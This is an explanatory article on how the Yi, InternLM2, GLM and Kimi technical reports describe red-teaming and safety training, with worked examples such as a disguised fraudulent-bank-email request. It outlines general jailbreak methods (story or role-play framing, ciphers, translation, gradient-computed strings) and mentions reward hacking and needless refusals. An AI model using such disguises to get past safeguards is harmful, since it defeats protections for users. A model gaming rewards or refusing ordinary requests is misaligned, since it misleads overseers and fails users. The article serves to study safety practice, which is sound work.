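# Red-teaming in the InternLM, Yi, GLM and Kimi technical reports

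## The four model families and the meaning of red-teaming

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it behave unsafely to find its weaknesses and fix them. The attacker can be a person or another model. The usual tool is an attack prompt, an input written or generated to draw an unsafe answer. A jailbreak occurs when the prompt gets a model to answer a request it has learned to refuse. Companies commonly employ panels of people for this work, according to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of the field by Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues at the bank Capital One. Outsiders' knowledge of this work depends mostly on what each company chooses to report.

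The Chinese developers 01.AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI have written about red-teaming at very different lengths. All four release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters and anyone may run or retrain the models on their own machines. This makes training more important, because a filter that a company puts in front of its own chat service isn't included in the downloaded file. Any caution a private copy has must come from how the developer trained it.

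### The developers and their reports

01.AI published *Yi* (2024), the report on its models, in March. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) appeared the same month and describes a model that Shanghai AI Laboratory built with the company SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. In June, *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented the GLM-4 models and their predecessors, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published *Kimi K2* (2025) in July 2025.

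| Developer | Main report | Date | Models | Pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | *Yi* | March 2024 | 6 and 34 billion parameters | 3.1 trillion tokens |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | Cai and colleagues | March 2024 | 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters | 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens |
| Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | Zeng and colleagues | June 2024 | GLM-4 and GLM-4-Air (through Zhipu's own service), GLM-4-9B (open weights) | about 10 trillion tokens |
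| Moonshot AI | *Kimi K2* | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time | 15.5 trillion tokens |

All four developers have since reported on newer models. 01.AI reported on a successor, Yi-Lightning, in December 2024, and Shanghai AI Laboratory on a scientific model, Intern-S1, in August 2025. Moonshot AI published *Kimi K2.5* (2026) in February 2026. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the company then published a report on Kimi K3, together with the weights, on 27 July 2026. Zhipu, which now also goes by Z.ai, published *GLM-5* (2026) in February 2026.

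A technical report can be older than the model it is cited for. Zhipu announced its newest model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026, but the model card, *GLM-5.3*, still gives the February paper, which is about six months older, as the technical report. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Zhipu as saying that every gain over GLM-5.2 comes from post-training, the stage in which a model learns, among other things, what to refuse.

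A technical report is a developer's own paper on how it built and tested a model, written by the people who did the work. The InternLM2 report lists a hundred of them by name, but the Kimi K2 report credits only the "Kimi Team". Technical reports are usually not peer reviewed, and the developer can revise them later, as Moonshot AI did with a second version of the Kimi K2 report in February 2026.

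Technical reports have no required sections, and omissions are common. Cai and colleagues complain that earlier reports "seldom addressed" the processing of pre-training data, which they consider the most important factor at that stage. Developers who leave that out could also leave out red-teaming. 01.AI built its own evaluation set for helpfulness and harmlessness but published only results from outside leaderboards, explaining that its internal scores depended heavily on the grading criteria and might be unfair to other companies' models. The reasoning is respectable, but readers still do not have the harmlessness scores. Developers may also have a practical reason to say little about red-teaming, since publishing an attack prompt that still works would help people misuse the model.

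### One request on its way through training

Red-teaming can happen at several stages of a model's development, and it does something different at each. A red-teamer might, for example, ask for an email that pretends to be from a bank and tricks the reader into giving up a password.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, over trillions of tokens of text that developers have cleaned beforehand. Cai and colleagues blocked about 13 million web domains and 36,289 words, then ran two classifiers on the remaining text, one for toxic comments and one for pornography. They chose the blocked words cautiously, because blocking by single words can remove a lot of usable text. A fraudulent bank email would probably get past both classifiers, because a good one is polite and contains nothing obscene. Removing every such email wouldn't help much either, because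 a model could still write one by combining what it learned from honest bank letters and newspaper stories about fraud.

Red-teaming can do little at this stage. There is no model worth attacking until pre-training ends, and even then the model does not usually refuse requests, so an attacker has no refusals to bypass. At most, a red team can advise on the filters for the next model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, and the developer can include the request for the bank email with a refusal, perhaps adding advice on how to recognise such emails. The model may well then refuse the blunt request, but it may still comply when the same request is wrapped in a short story whose villain is a fraudster. The red team's job is to find that version so that the developer can add it to the data with a safe answer. 01.AI computed its training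 loss only on the answers, so an attack prompt in the data teaches the model how to respond to the attack without also teaching it to write one.

The effect of a few such examples must depend partly on the size of the fine-tuning dataset. 01.AI fine-tuned Yi on fewer than 10,000 dialogues, while Cai and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM2 on 10 million examples. A hundred attack prompts would make up more than 1 per cent of the Yi data and 0.001 per cent of the InternLM2 data.

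After SFT, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers, and the chat model is then trained to write answers that score highly. In the bank email example, one answer is the fraudulent email and the other is a refusal, and the annotator prefers the refusal.

InternLM2's reward model learns more from a new attack than from a familiar one because of how its loss is weighted. If the preferred answer scores *r₁* and the rejected one *r₂*, the model's confidence in the correct ranking is *P* = σ(*r₁* − *r₂*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ordinary loss for the pair is −log *P*. Cai and colleagues multiply it by (1 − 2 × max(0, *P* − ½))², which shrinks towards zero as the model grows more certain of a correct ranking and stays at 1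 when the ranking is wrong.

Suppose the refusal of the blunt request scores 2 and the fraudulent email scores −1. Then *P* is about 0.95, the factor is about 0.009, and the pair contributes almost nothing to the loss. If the refusal scores 0 and the email 1 in the short-story version, *P* falls to 0.27, the factor is 1, and the loss is about three thousand times as large. The scores are invented, but the formula is the paper's, leaving out a small penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5. Another thousand blunt requests would barely change such a reward model, but one disguised request that it still ranks wrongly would change it.

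RLHF can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of answering better. For example, a flawed reward model might give high safety scores to a model that refuses every request containing the word "bank", even though that model would be useless to a customer who wants to know whether an email is genuine. Cai and colleagues list this conflict between helpful and harmless answers as one of the two problems their method is meant to solve. Moonshot AI also works at the reinforcement-learning stage, where it uses one model to write attacks on another.

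In the last stage, testers send the finished model attack prompts, such as the bank request in plain and disguised forms. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that draw an unsafe answer, and the passing rate is the share that get an acceptable one. The findings change the model only if the developer goes back to an earlier stage, though the operator of a chat service can add a filter in front of it. Open weights make this the one stage that anyone can carry out, since outsiders can test the same file that the developer released.

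### What red-teaming is not

Purpura and colleagues define red-teaming as proactively attacking or testing language models to identify their vulnerabilities. The working definition at the start of this section adds the intention to fix those vulnerabilities, because a technical report describes how a model was made, and finding a weakness contributes to that only if someone fixes it. Feffer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper the survey cites, argue that the field has no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or how to evaluate it. Readers therefore don't learn much from the statement alone that a company "has a red team".

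Red-teaming is easy to confuse with two other kinds of safety work, data filtering and benchmark testing. Zeng and colleagues describe all three. Before pre-training, they removed blacklisted web pages and text containing sensitive keywords. They kept a red team that asked the model tricky questions. They also tested the model on SafetyBench, a published set of multiple-choice questions in seven areas, including mental health and privacy.

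Developers can finish filtering the training text before the model exists, so filtering doesn't involve attacking the model. It may well make the model less inclined to produce abuse or pornography, but a count of blocked domains is not evidence of how the model behaves when someone tries to elicit such content.

A fixed benchmark does examine behaviour, but it gives every model the same questions, whereas a red-teamer who meets a refusal tries something else. SafetyBench's section on illegal activities tests what Zeng and colleagues call "basic knowledge of law", so a model could correctly choose the option that calls the bank email a crime and then write one for the next user who asks. Benchmarks also miss what their makers did not think of. Purpura and colleagues note that GPT-4 proved vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training data, which its safety training had not covered.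 An English test set would not have revealed this. However, benchmarks allow comparison between models, while red-teaming mostly does not, because each team invents its own attacks.

Red-teaming and benchmarking can overlap. A team can store its successful attack prompts and replay them against later models. The collection then works as a benchmark, with the same advantages and the same tendency to become outdated.

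### Four questions for any report

To judge or repeat a developer's red-teaming, a reader needs to know who attacks the model, how they make the prompts, how many rounds they run, and how the findings enter the training data.

Who the attackers are gives a fair idea of what they will miss. Purpura and colleagues report that human panels did much better than the automated methods of the time at attacks spread over several turns of conversation, though newer automated methods have since appeared. Crowd workers, however, tended to write prompts from a template, which adds volume but not much coverage. People are also expensive, while a model can generate attacks continuously. Red-teaming by experts therefore differs materially from red-teaming by annotators or by an attack model, and anyone repeating the work would need to know how many people took part, what training they had and which languages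 they worked in.

Testers can write attack prompts one at a time, translate them, put them in cipher, or set them in a role-play. In automated red-teaming, one model writes an attack, a judge model decides whether it worked, and the attacker revises its prompt and tries again. Attackers who have a model's weights can also use gradient descent to compute a string of characters that breaks its defences. These strings look like gibberish, and according to Purpura and colleagues, filters that flag improbable text commonly stop them. But such filters sit outside the model, and because the weights of the four families here are public, anyone can run a private copy without them. A pass rate means little unless the reader knows which of these methods it covers, since a model that refuses every blunt request for the bank email may fail on half the disguised ones.

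For training, a round means one full cycle of attacking the model, retraining it on the findings and attacking it again, though writers also use the word for a single attempt in an attack loop. The second attack tests whether the retraining worked. Without it, a developer knows what was wrong with the old model but can only hope that the new one is better. The new model may have learned to refuse a request framed as a short story about a fraudster and still comply when the same request is framed as a stage play. Attack success rates for each round, measured on new attacks, would show whether retraining was reducing the model's weaknesses or only replacing them with others.

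Repeating the work most often depends on the last question. Findings can become SFT examples, preference pairs for a reward model or prompts for reinforcement learning, or they can go unused in training. Someone has to write or choose the safe answer that replaces the bad one, and that choice determines whether the model explains itself, offers something useful or just declines. The number of examples also matters, since the Yi and InternLM2 fine-tuning sets differ in size a thousandfold. The reader also needs to know whether the developer kept some attack prompts out of training, because a model tested on the same prompts it was trained on may pass every test by memorizing the answers.

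## Attack prompts as training data in the Yi reports

01.AI put attack prompts into the training data for its Yi models. It has not said publicly who wrote them, how many there were or whether anyone had tried them on the model first.

The very short safety section of *Yi* introduces a framework called the Responsible AI Safety Engine (RAISE). RAISE is meant to cover pre-training, alignment (here, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and deployment, but the section discusses only the first two. In pre-training, filters removed private data and reduced sexual, violent and extremist text. One filter, a "safety scorer", discarded toxic web pages, a category in which 01.AI includes violence, pornography and political propaganda.

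For alignment, 01.AI listed 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech, self-harm, privacy breaches, cybersecurity threats, superstition and "environmental disharmony", a term the company does not define. It cites two earlier works as guides: a 2022 paper by Glaese and colleagues on improving dialogue agents through human judgements, and BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset of human preferences about safety. 01.AI then assembled datasets for its categories and mixed them with the SFT dialogues.

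Only one sentence in *Yi* deals with attacks. It states that 01.AI included "a targeted set of prompts simulating attack scenarios" in the alignment phase, and that this "effectively improved the model's resilience against malicious use". The report does not use the term "red-teaming".

### Training on attacks without attacking the model

The phrase "prompts simulating attack scenarios" could truthfully describe training data produced with or without red-teaming. An engineer at 01.AI might attack an early Yi chat model, find that it writes a fraudulent bank email when the request is framed as a short story, and add that prompt to the training data with a safe answer. That would be red-teaming. The engineer could also download a public list of jailbreaks and write a refusal for each one without testing the model, which would not be red-teaming.

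The two methods also fix different weaknesses. A downloaded list contains attacks that worked on other models. Yi may already refuse many of them, so training on them would teach it little, and the list will miss weaknesses specific to Yi. A mostly English list, for instance, would be a poor guide to the weaknesses of a model trained on both Chinese and English text. 01.AI used some public material, since *Yi* mentions open-source prompts for several areas of the fine-tuning set, including safety. It is unknown whether the attack prompts also came from public sources.

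The more generous reading has some support. "Targeted" may mean that 01.AI aimed the prompts at weaknesses someone had found in Yi. The company's engineers also revised the fine-tuning data over several iterations, partly in response to user feedback, which could have included reports of unsafe answers. Most importantly, a claim of improvement implies a comparison, so presumably someone attacked the model both with and without the extra training.

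However, "targeted" could equally mean aimed at malicious use in general, and "simulating" suggests that staff wrote the prompts instead of collecting ones that had worked. 01.AI presents its iterations as a way to get better answers and does not connect them with attacks. The sentence is good evidence that 01.AI trained Yi on attack prompts, but weak evidence of red-teaming, which the company may have done but never claims. By comparison, Zhipu mentions a red team for GLM-4, and Moonshot AI explains how a model generated attacks for Kimi K2.

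01.AI also leaves out the answers, the only part of each example that Yi was trained to produce. They might have been bare refusals or explanations of how to recognise a fraudulent email, and the two would produce noticeably different assistants.

### How many safety examples there could have been

The rest of *Yi* allows a rough estimate of the safety data's size. The whole fine-tuning set had fewer than 10,000 dialogues, and 01.AI's engineers checked every one. To balance the model's abilities, the company compared different data mixtures in an approximate grid search, testing proportions of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 for each ability. It did not publish the proportions it chose.

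The figures below are therefore inferred. They assume that safety counted as one of the abilities, that the proportions refer to the whole set, and that the set held the full 10,000 dialogues. The last column uses 01.AI's batch size of 64 training sequences per model update and assumes one dialogue per sequence.

| Safety share of the set | Safety dialogues | Average per harm category | Average per batch |
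|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 156 | 11 | 1 |
| 1/32 | 312 | 22 | 2 |
| 1/16 | 625 | 45 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 1,250 | 89 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2,500 | 179 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 5,000 | 357 | 32 |

It seems reasonable to guess that about 1/8 of the dialogues concerned safety. 01.AI lists eight areas that its prompts covered, including mathematics, coding, creative writing and safety. An even split would give each area 1,250 dialogues, but the split may have been uneven.

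The proportions are more likely fractions of the data 01.AI had for each ability than shares of the whole set, because a share of 1 for any ability would leave no room for the others. The amount of safety data would then depend on the size of the original safety collection, which is unknown. If that collection held 1,000 dialogues, the search would have covered amounts from 16 to 1,000.

The limit of 10,000 may not include the safety data, because *Yi* states that 01.AI mixed safety datasets "with" its dialogue data. The training schedule gives a second, looser limit. 01.AI trained for 300 steps with 64 sequences in each, or 19,200 sequences in total. If each sequence held one dialogue, the model would have seen either 10,000 dialogues about twice each, or those 10,000 and about 9,200 others once each. Packing several short dialogues into one sequence would raise this limit, and *Yi* does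 not mention whether 01.AI did so.

The attack prompts were presumably only part of the safety data, since 01.AI mentions them separately from the datasets for the 14 categories. If they made up a tenth of 1,250 dialogues, there were 125 of them. Fourteen categories, two languages and four disguises (say a story, a role-play, a cipher and a translation) give 112 combinations, so each would get about one example. The fraudulent bank email might appear as a story once in Chinese and once in English, or not at all.

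The claim of better resilience could still be true. 01.AI found in preliminary experiments that a small set of hand-annotated examples gave better results than several hundred thousand open-source ones, and a model may well learn to refuse harmful requests in general from a hundred good examples. But this finding was about overall chat quality. Attackers deliberately look for requests unlike those in the training data, and so few examples would leave out most of the ways to disguise a request. Only a test with new attacks could show how far the model's refusals extended beyond the training examples.

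### The claim of better resilience

01.AI had an in-house harmlessness set with items of varying difficulty, which gave it at least some of the means to run such a test. The company said it withheld the results because they might be unfair to other companies' models, but that concern does not apply to comparing Yi with itself.

To support the claim in *Yi*, 01.AI could have given the model the same attack prompts before and after the extra training and graded both sets of answers by the same criteria. This test would not have involved another company's model, and reporting the two attack success rates and the number of prompts would have been enough.

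The grid search may have produced such figures as a by-product, because trying several proportions for each ability means training versions of the model with more and less of that ability's data. 01.AI chose between mixtures using validation results and its in-house human evaluation sets. If the harmlessness set was one of these, the company could see how harmlessness changed with the amount of safety data. But the set would then no longer have been an independent test of the final model, because 01.AI would have picked the mixture that did well on it.

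01.AI published scores from AlpacaEval, which compares a chat model's answers with reference answers from an older OpenAI model; Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of the replies they are shown; and SuperCLUE, which ranks models on their command of Chinese. None of these scores measures resistance to attacks. Yi-34B-Chat won 94.08 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons. A model that refused a large share of ordinary requests could hardly have won so many, so the score is modest evidence that the safety training had not made Yi useless. 01.AI used the standard academic benchmarks only to check that alignment had not damaged the model's knowledge and abilities.

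### RAISE in Yi-Lightning

By the end of 2024, 01.AI no longer limited its fine-tuning data to 10,000 dialogues. It fine-tuned Yi-1.5, released in May 2024, on 3 million examples, according to *Yi (01.AI)*, a wiki-style page on systems-analysis.ru. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 1.3 million SFT samples plus another 300,000 for the company's new flagship. One sixty-fourth of those 1.6 million samples would be 25,000. The engineers are unlikely to have examined each sample, as they had for the first Yi models.

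The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* also describes RAISE more fully and divides it into four parts:

| Part | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE-1 | Pre-training | Classifiers filter the training text for errors, bias and private data |
| RAISE-2 | SFT and RLHF | Scores and rewards encourage safe answers and penalise harmful ones |
| RAISE-3 | Serving, input | A filter looks for malicious, discriminatory or hateful requests |
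| RAISE-4 | Serving, output | Checks in real time cover values, bias, legality, accuracy and appropriateness |

RAISE-3 and RAISE-4 cover deployment, which 01.AI had named as part of RAISE in March but had not discussed. RAISE-3 is the only part connected with jailbreaks, since 01.AI writes that it minimises the risk of someone manipulating the model. 01.AI offers Yi-Lightning through its own developer platform, where it can run such filters on every request.

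The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* contains less about attacks than the earlier Yi report. It no longer mentions the set of prompts simulating attack scenarios, and its description of RAISE-2 includes no replacement. It does not mention attackers, a way of generating attacks or any safety score, and none of the eight academic benchmarks in its evaluation is a safety test. The words "red teaming" occur once, in the title of a paper by other researchers. 01.AI cites that paper alongside well-known papers on jailbreaks in a general sentence on the importance of safety, so its staff evidently knew the field. An appendix lists three people under "Safety" without describing what they did.

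The online stage of Yi-Lightning's preference training resembles a series of red-teaming rounds, although 01.AI does not tie it to safety. The company used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement-learning step. In the online stage, the newest version of the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 01.AI used a reward model to form a pair from them for the next iteration. The company ran two iterations. If the prompts included attacks, the model would have faced the same kind of attack again after retraining. 01.AI classifies its preference prompts by complexity, clarity of intent and subject, and the subjects it gives as examples are mathematics, code and general questions.

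Even with attack prompts, the method would produce few useful pairs for attacks that almost always work. A useful pair needs one safe and one unsafe answer among the 16. If the model gives in to an attack with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance of getting both kinds is 1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This chance is nearly 100 per cent for an attack that works half the time, about 15 per cent for one that works 99 times in 100, and zero for one that always works, because the model never writes the refusal it is supposed to prefer. Somebody would have to find that attack and write the safe answer by hand, which a red team can do for SFT.

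### What 01.AI has promised since

01.AI does not appear to have published an account of red-teaming since the Yi-Lightning report. In December 2024, however, it and Zhipu were among 17 companies that signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), which lists 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology", a literal translation of its Chinese name. The signatories promise to have "red-teaming experts" test their models before each release or update, and to disclose their safety measures.

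This is more specific about attackers than anything in the Yi reports, since it calls for experts and sets a time for their work. It does not say how they should create their prompts or whether the findings should be used in training. It is also not evidence that anyone red-teamed Yi-Lightning, which had been on Chatbot Arena since 16 October. A successor text from July 2025, which the Chinese security site Secrss (2025) reposted, keeps the red-teaming promise and says signatories will disclose what they have done, but it does not list the signatories.

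MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that 01.AI had also signed the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul ones, which also include red-teaming for severe threats. The Seoul signatories promise to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess the risks of their models. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, named twelve companies that had published one, and 01.AI was not among them.

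## Human red teams in the GLM reports

In the safety section of the GLM-4 report, Zeng and colleagues write that Zhipu AI has a red team that "constantly challenges the model" with tricky questions likely to produce unsafe answers. They collect all the harmful question-answer pairs from GLM-4, improve them with human annotations and use the results for further alignment. The account is only two sentences long, but it explains how Zhipu AI uses attacks on its own model to change that model's training. Neither Yi report describes a similar process for Yi's own models.

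### The repair loop step by step

Zeng and colleagues print no examples, so this one is invented. A red-teamer poses as a tired mother and tells GLM-4 that her grandmother always gave babies a little honey at bedtime. Her son is four months old and won't sleep, and she asks how much to give him. The question is tricky because it assumes that giving him honey is safe and asks only about the amount. If GLM-4 replied that half a teaspoon is plenty, the answer would be unsafe, because honey can carry spores that cause botulism in babies under a year old.

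The red-teamer or a reviewer marks the answer as harmful and saves it with the question. An annotator then writes a better answer, which tells the parent not to give the baby honey before his first birthday, because of the risk of botulism, and to see a doctor if he still won't sleep. Zhipu trains GLM-4 on the original question and the new answer, along with other alignment data. The model should then warn the next parent who asks, instead of recommending a dose of honey.

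The result depends heavily on the annotator. A refusal to discuss medical matters would also count as safe, but a mother who received it might well still give her baby the honey. Zeng and colleagues list "response rejection", apparently meaning needless refusals, alongside safety among the problems that RLHF helps reduce, so they evidently knew that a model can become too cautious. They do not describe the instructions annotators received for harmful pairs.

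Zhipu also checked every alignment sample, including the corrected example, for safety and removed any that posed a risk. The report does not explain whether this filter judged the question and answer together or reacted to alarming words in the question. The first approach should keep the honey example, but the second would remove many of the red team's most useful examples, especially jailbreaks.

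The honey question isn't a jailbreak, since the mother means no harm. "Tricky questions" could cover innocent questions with a hidden danger, like hers, disguised requests for a fraudulent bank email, or both. A team that worked mainly on the innocent kind would make GLM-4 a more careful adviser but do little for its resistance to deliberate misuse.

The word "constantly" suggests that the team kept attacking the model after each retraining. If so, Zhipu ran something like rounds of red-teaming, but Zeng and colleagues do not say how many or mention anyone retesting a retrained model for old weaknesses.

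The open-weight model, GLM-4-9B, was probably trained on the corrections too, since it went through the same post-training pipeline, with the same data, as the May 2024 version of GLM-4. But the red team's pairs came from GLM-4, and a smaller model is likely to make mistakes of its own. Zeng and colleagues do not mention separate red-teaming for GLM-4-9B.

### Who attacks and who corrects

The report does not give the red team's size or employer. Its members could have been Zhipu staff, Tsinghua students, contractors or a mixture. They were presumably people, though they may have used a model to help write attacks.

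The languages the red-teamers worked in are also unknown. Zhipu aligned GLM-4 primarily for Chinese and English, but the pre-training data included a small amount of text in 24 other languages. The model may therefore understand a harmful question in a language that no red-teamer tried.

Zeng and colleagues also give no rule for deciding when red-team results are good enough to release a model. The team attacks constantly, yet Zhipu had to release particular versions, one in January 2024 and an upgraded one in May. Zhipu must either have judged the remaining failures acceptable or released the models without considering whether they were. With a rule such as "no release while more than 2 per cent of new attacks succeed", outsiders would know when the red team's findings could delay a release.

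The GLM reports give more detail about annotators in general. For the first generation, ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM-130B, the model developers annotated most of the prompt-response pairs. For later models, Zhipu combined in-house annotation with proprietary data acquired from third parties, under what the report calls strict quality control. Annotators scored answers for safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and human preference.

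Nothing in the report indicates that the red team came from the same pool as the annotators. Red-teamers also do different work, because they have to think of questions that will produce bad answers rather than judge answers that already exist. Someone who is good at spotting the danger in the honey answer might never have come up with the grandmother.

The harmful pairs may not all have come from the red team. Zhipu runs a public chat service on its GLM models, so "all harmful question-answer pairs from GLM-4" could include conversations with ordinary users. But the sentence containing this phrase directly follows the one about the red team, so it more likely refers only to the red team's pairs.

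### Fine-tuning or preference training

Zhipu could have used the corrected honey example in SFT and thrown away the half-teaspoon answer, or kept both answers as a preference pair for a reward model, as in InternLM2's training.

Zeng and colleagues write only of "further model alignment", without specifying SFT or preference training. Their use of "annotation" doesn't show which they mean, since annotators elsewhere in the report both produce prompt-response pairs, which suits SFT, and score answers, which suits preference training. One list of post-training stages puts "safety alignment" after SFT and RLHF as a separate item, so the pairs may have had their own stage.

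*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from two months earlier, describes preference training at Zhipu in much more detail. Annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and chose one, considering both helpfulness and safety. The paper reports 221,866 comparisons but does not mention a red team.

Several of Zhipu's RLHF procedures would have made RLHF a poor route for red-team findings. A classifier scored each prompt, and Zhipu kept only those with a clear intention and clear meaning that a model could reasonably answer. The honey question would pass, but a request in cipher probably would not, and a disguised request is deliberately unclear about its intention. Before reinforcement learning, Zhipu also had the model write several answers to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the reward model scored them all nearly the same. This could have removed a question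 that GLM-4 always got wrong, much as an attack that always works would yield no pairs in Yi-Lightning's online training. A human-written correction used in SFT avoids that problem. This is a reason to think that the harmful pairs went into SFT, though Zhipu could have handled them separately from the ordinary prompts.

Later reinforcement learning can undo what a model learned in SFT. Hou and colleagues found that a model trained in SFT to call itself ChatGLM went back to calling itself "an AI assistant" after RLHF. It also became worse at producing valid JSON, a standard data format. A warning about honey could presumably fade in the same way. To counter this, they included a small set of human-annotated examples in reinforcement learning. At each step, they trained the model both to increase its reward on one set of prompts and to reproduce the human answers on another. Red-team corrections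 would be obvious candidates for that second set, but the paper does not say that Zhipu included any.

Annotators also gave each comparison a single verdict on overall quality, which combined safety with helpfulness, and the reward model learned only from that verdict. An annotator who knew nothing about infant botulism might prefer the half-teaspoon answer because it is friendly and gives the mother what she asked for. The reward model for the 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM matched carefully checked human choices 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

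Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF made ChatGLM's answers safer and more helpful, but they publish no separate safety test. In their human evaluation, annotators compared the RLHF and SFT models' answers to 400 Chinese instructions in eight subjects, which included creative writing, mathematics and programming but not safety. The annotators preferred the RLHF model's answer in 30 per cent of cases and the SFT model's in 15 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

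### A human red team with published numbers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the American company Anthropic, gives some idea of what a fuller account of human red-teaming looks like, though the models it tested are long out of date. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who carried out 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

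About 50 of the 324 red-team members produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The headcount therefore makes the team sound more varied than it was. If Zhipu ever publishes the size of its own red team, readers will still need to know how many members did most of the attacking.

In Ganguli and colleagues' study, crowdworkers saw two possible answers at every turn of a conversation and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices, from attacks on one version of the 52-billion-parameter model, to train a preference model that scored answers for harmlessness. They then used its scores to train new versions by RLHF, which crowdworkers also attacked. The GLM-4 report does not describe a second round of attacks on the retrained model.

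In red-teaming, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but the other types of model showed no such trend. The most resistant type generated 16 answers and showed the attacker only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful, though it succeeded partly by being evasive. Even the improved models gave harmful answers in many conversations.

Another result makes Zhipu's promise to collect "all" harmful pairs look harder to keep. Reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and rated how successful each had been. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and it rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Careful people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so which pairs are collected depends on who judges them and by what rules.

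Using 324 crowdworkers did not guarantee that Anthropic covered every kind of attack either. Its staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, an attack that the released dataset does not contain. The researchers also saw no attempts to make the models write harmful programs, although the training data included some Python code. Crowdworkers who are paid by the task have little reason to spend hours looking for a new kind of attack. A small expert team at Zhipu could have done either better or much worse than Anthropic's crowdworkers.

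### What the SafetyBench scores measure

The only safety figures in the GLM-4 report come from SafetyBench. The May 2024 version of GLM-4 scored 87.2 per cent, against 87.5 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 89.7 for the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. These scores do not measure the process of repairing the model after red-teaming.

*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,435 multiple-choice questions taken from existing datasets, exams (including Chinese middle-school papers) and items that ChatGPT wrote and people checked. One question is about which of several ways to stop food drying out in a microwave are safe. Red teams write adversarial prompts to provoke harmful answers, but Zhang and colleagues state that the set contains none. They consider this an ethical advantage because nobody can use the questions to attack a model.

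Zhipu used only a filtered Chinese subset, with 300 questions in each of seven categories, 2,100 in all. Zhang and colleagues had made it by removing questions with highly sensitive keywords, because Chinese companies' online services block many sensitive queries before the model can answer. They had already left out an eighth category, "Sensitive Topics", because the right answers to political questions might differ between Chinese and English. The keyword filtering has a fair purpose, since a blocked question would otherwise count against a model that might have known the answer. But it probably removed some of the subjects a red team would test hardest.

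GLM-4 and Claude 3 Opus differ by 0.3 points, or about six of the 2,100 questions. With that many questions, the standard error of a score near 87 is about 0.7 points, so the two models are level. GPT-4's lead of 2.5 points is more likely to be real. Zeng and colleagues say that GLM-4 falls behind the GPT-4 family especially on physical health, but in their results this is true only of the oldest of the three GPT-4 versions they tested. Both GPT-4 Turbo models scored 92.0 in that category, slightly below GLM-4. The gap is larger and more consistent in unfairness and bias, where GLM-4 scored 66.0 and the three GPT-4 versions scored between 73.3 and 75.0.

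| Category | ChatGLM2 | GLM-4 (May 2024) | GLM-4.5 | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 88.7 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Illegal activities | 92.3 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Mental health | 94.3 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Offensiveness | 83.7 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| Physical health | 92.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Privacy and property | 89.7 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Unfairness and bias | 66.3 | 66.0 | 77.4 | 73.3 |
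| Overall | 86.8 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The ChatGLM2 scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested Zhipu's earlier model on the same Chinese subset of SafetyBench. Their GPT-4 scores match those in the GLM-4 report in every category, which suggests that the comparison is sound. The overall score rose by 0.4 points from ChatGLM2 to GLM-4, which amounts to eight or nine questions. This small gain is not a fair measure of the red team's work, because the team's corrections concern questions that aren't in the benchmark.

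Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that the multiple-choice scores are related to how models behave. They rewrote 70 difficult questions as ordinary requests and checked by hand whether six models answered safely. Across the models, the share of safe answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the multiple-choice scores when the request still listed the options, and 0.91 when it was open, such as asking how to stop food drying out.

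The experiment covered only six models, and the open requests hid large differences between them. The weakest model chose the right option 23 per cent of the time but safely answered 76 per cent of the open requests. More importantly, nobody in the experiment was trying to trick the models. A high score may well indicate that a model gives sensible advice to people who ask plainly, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a request for a bank email disguised as a short story.

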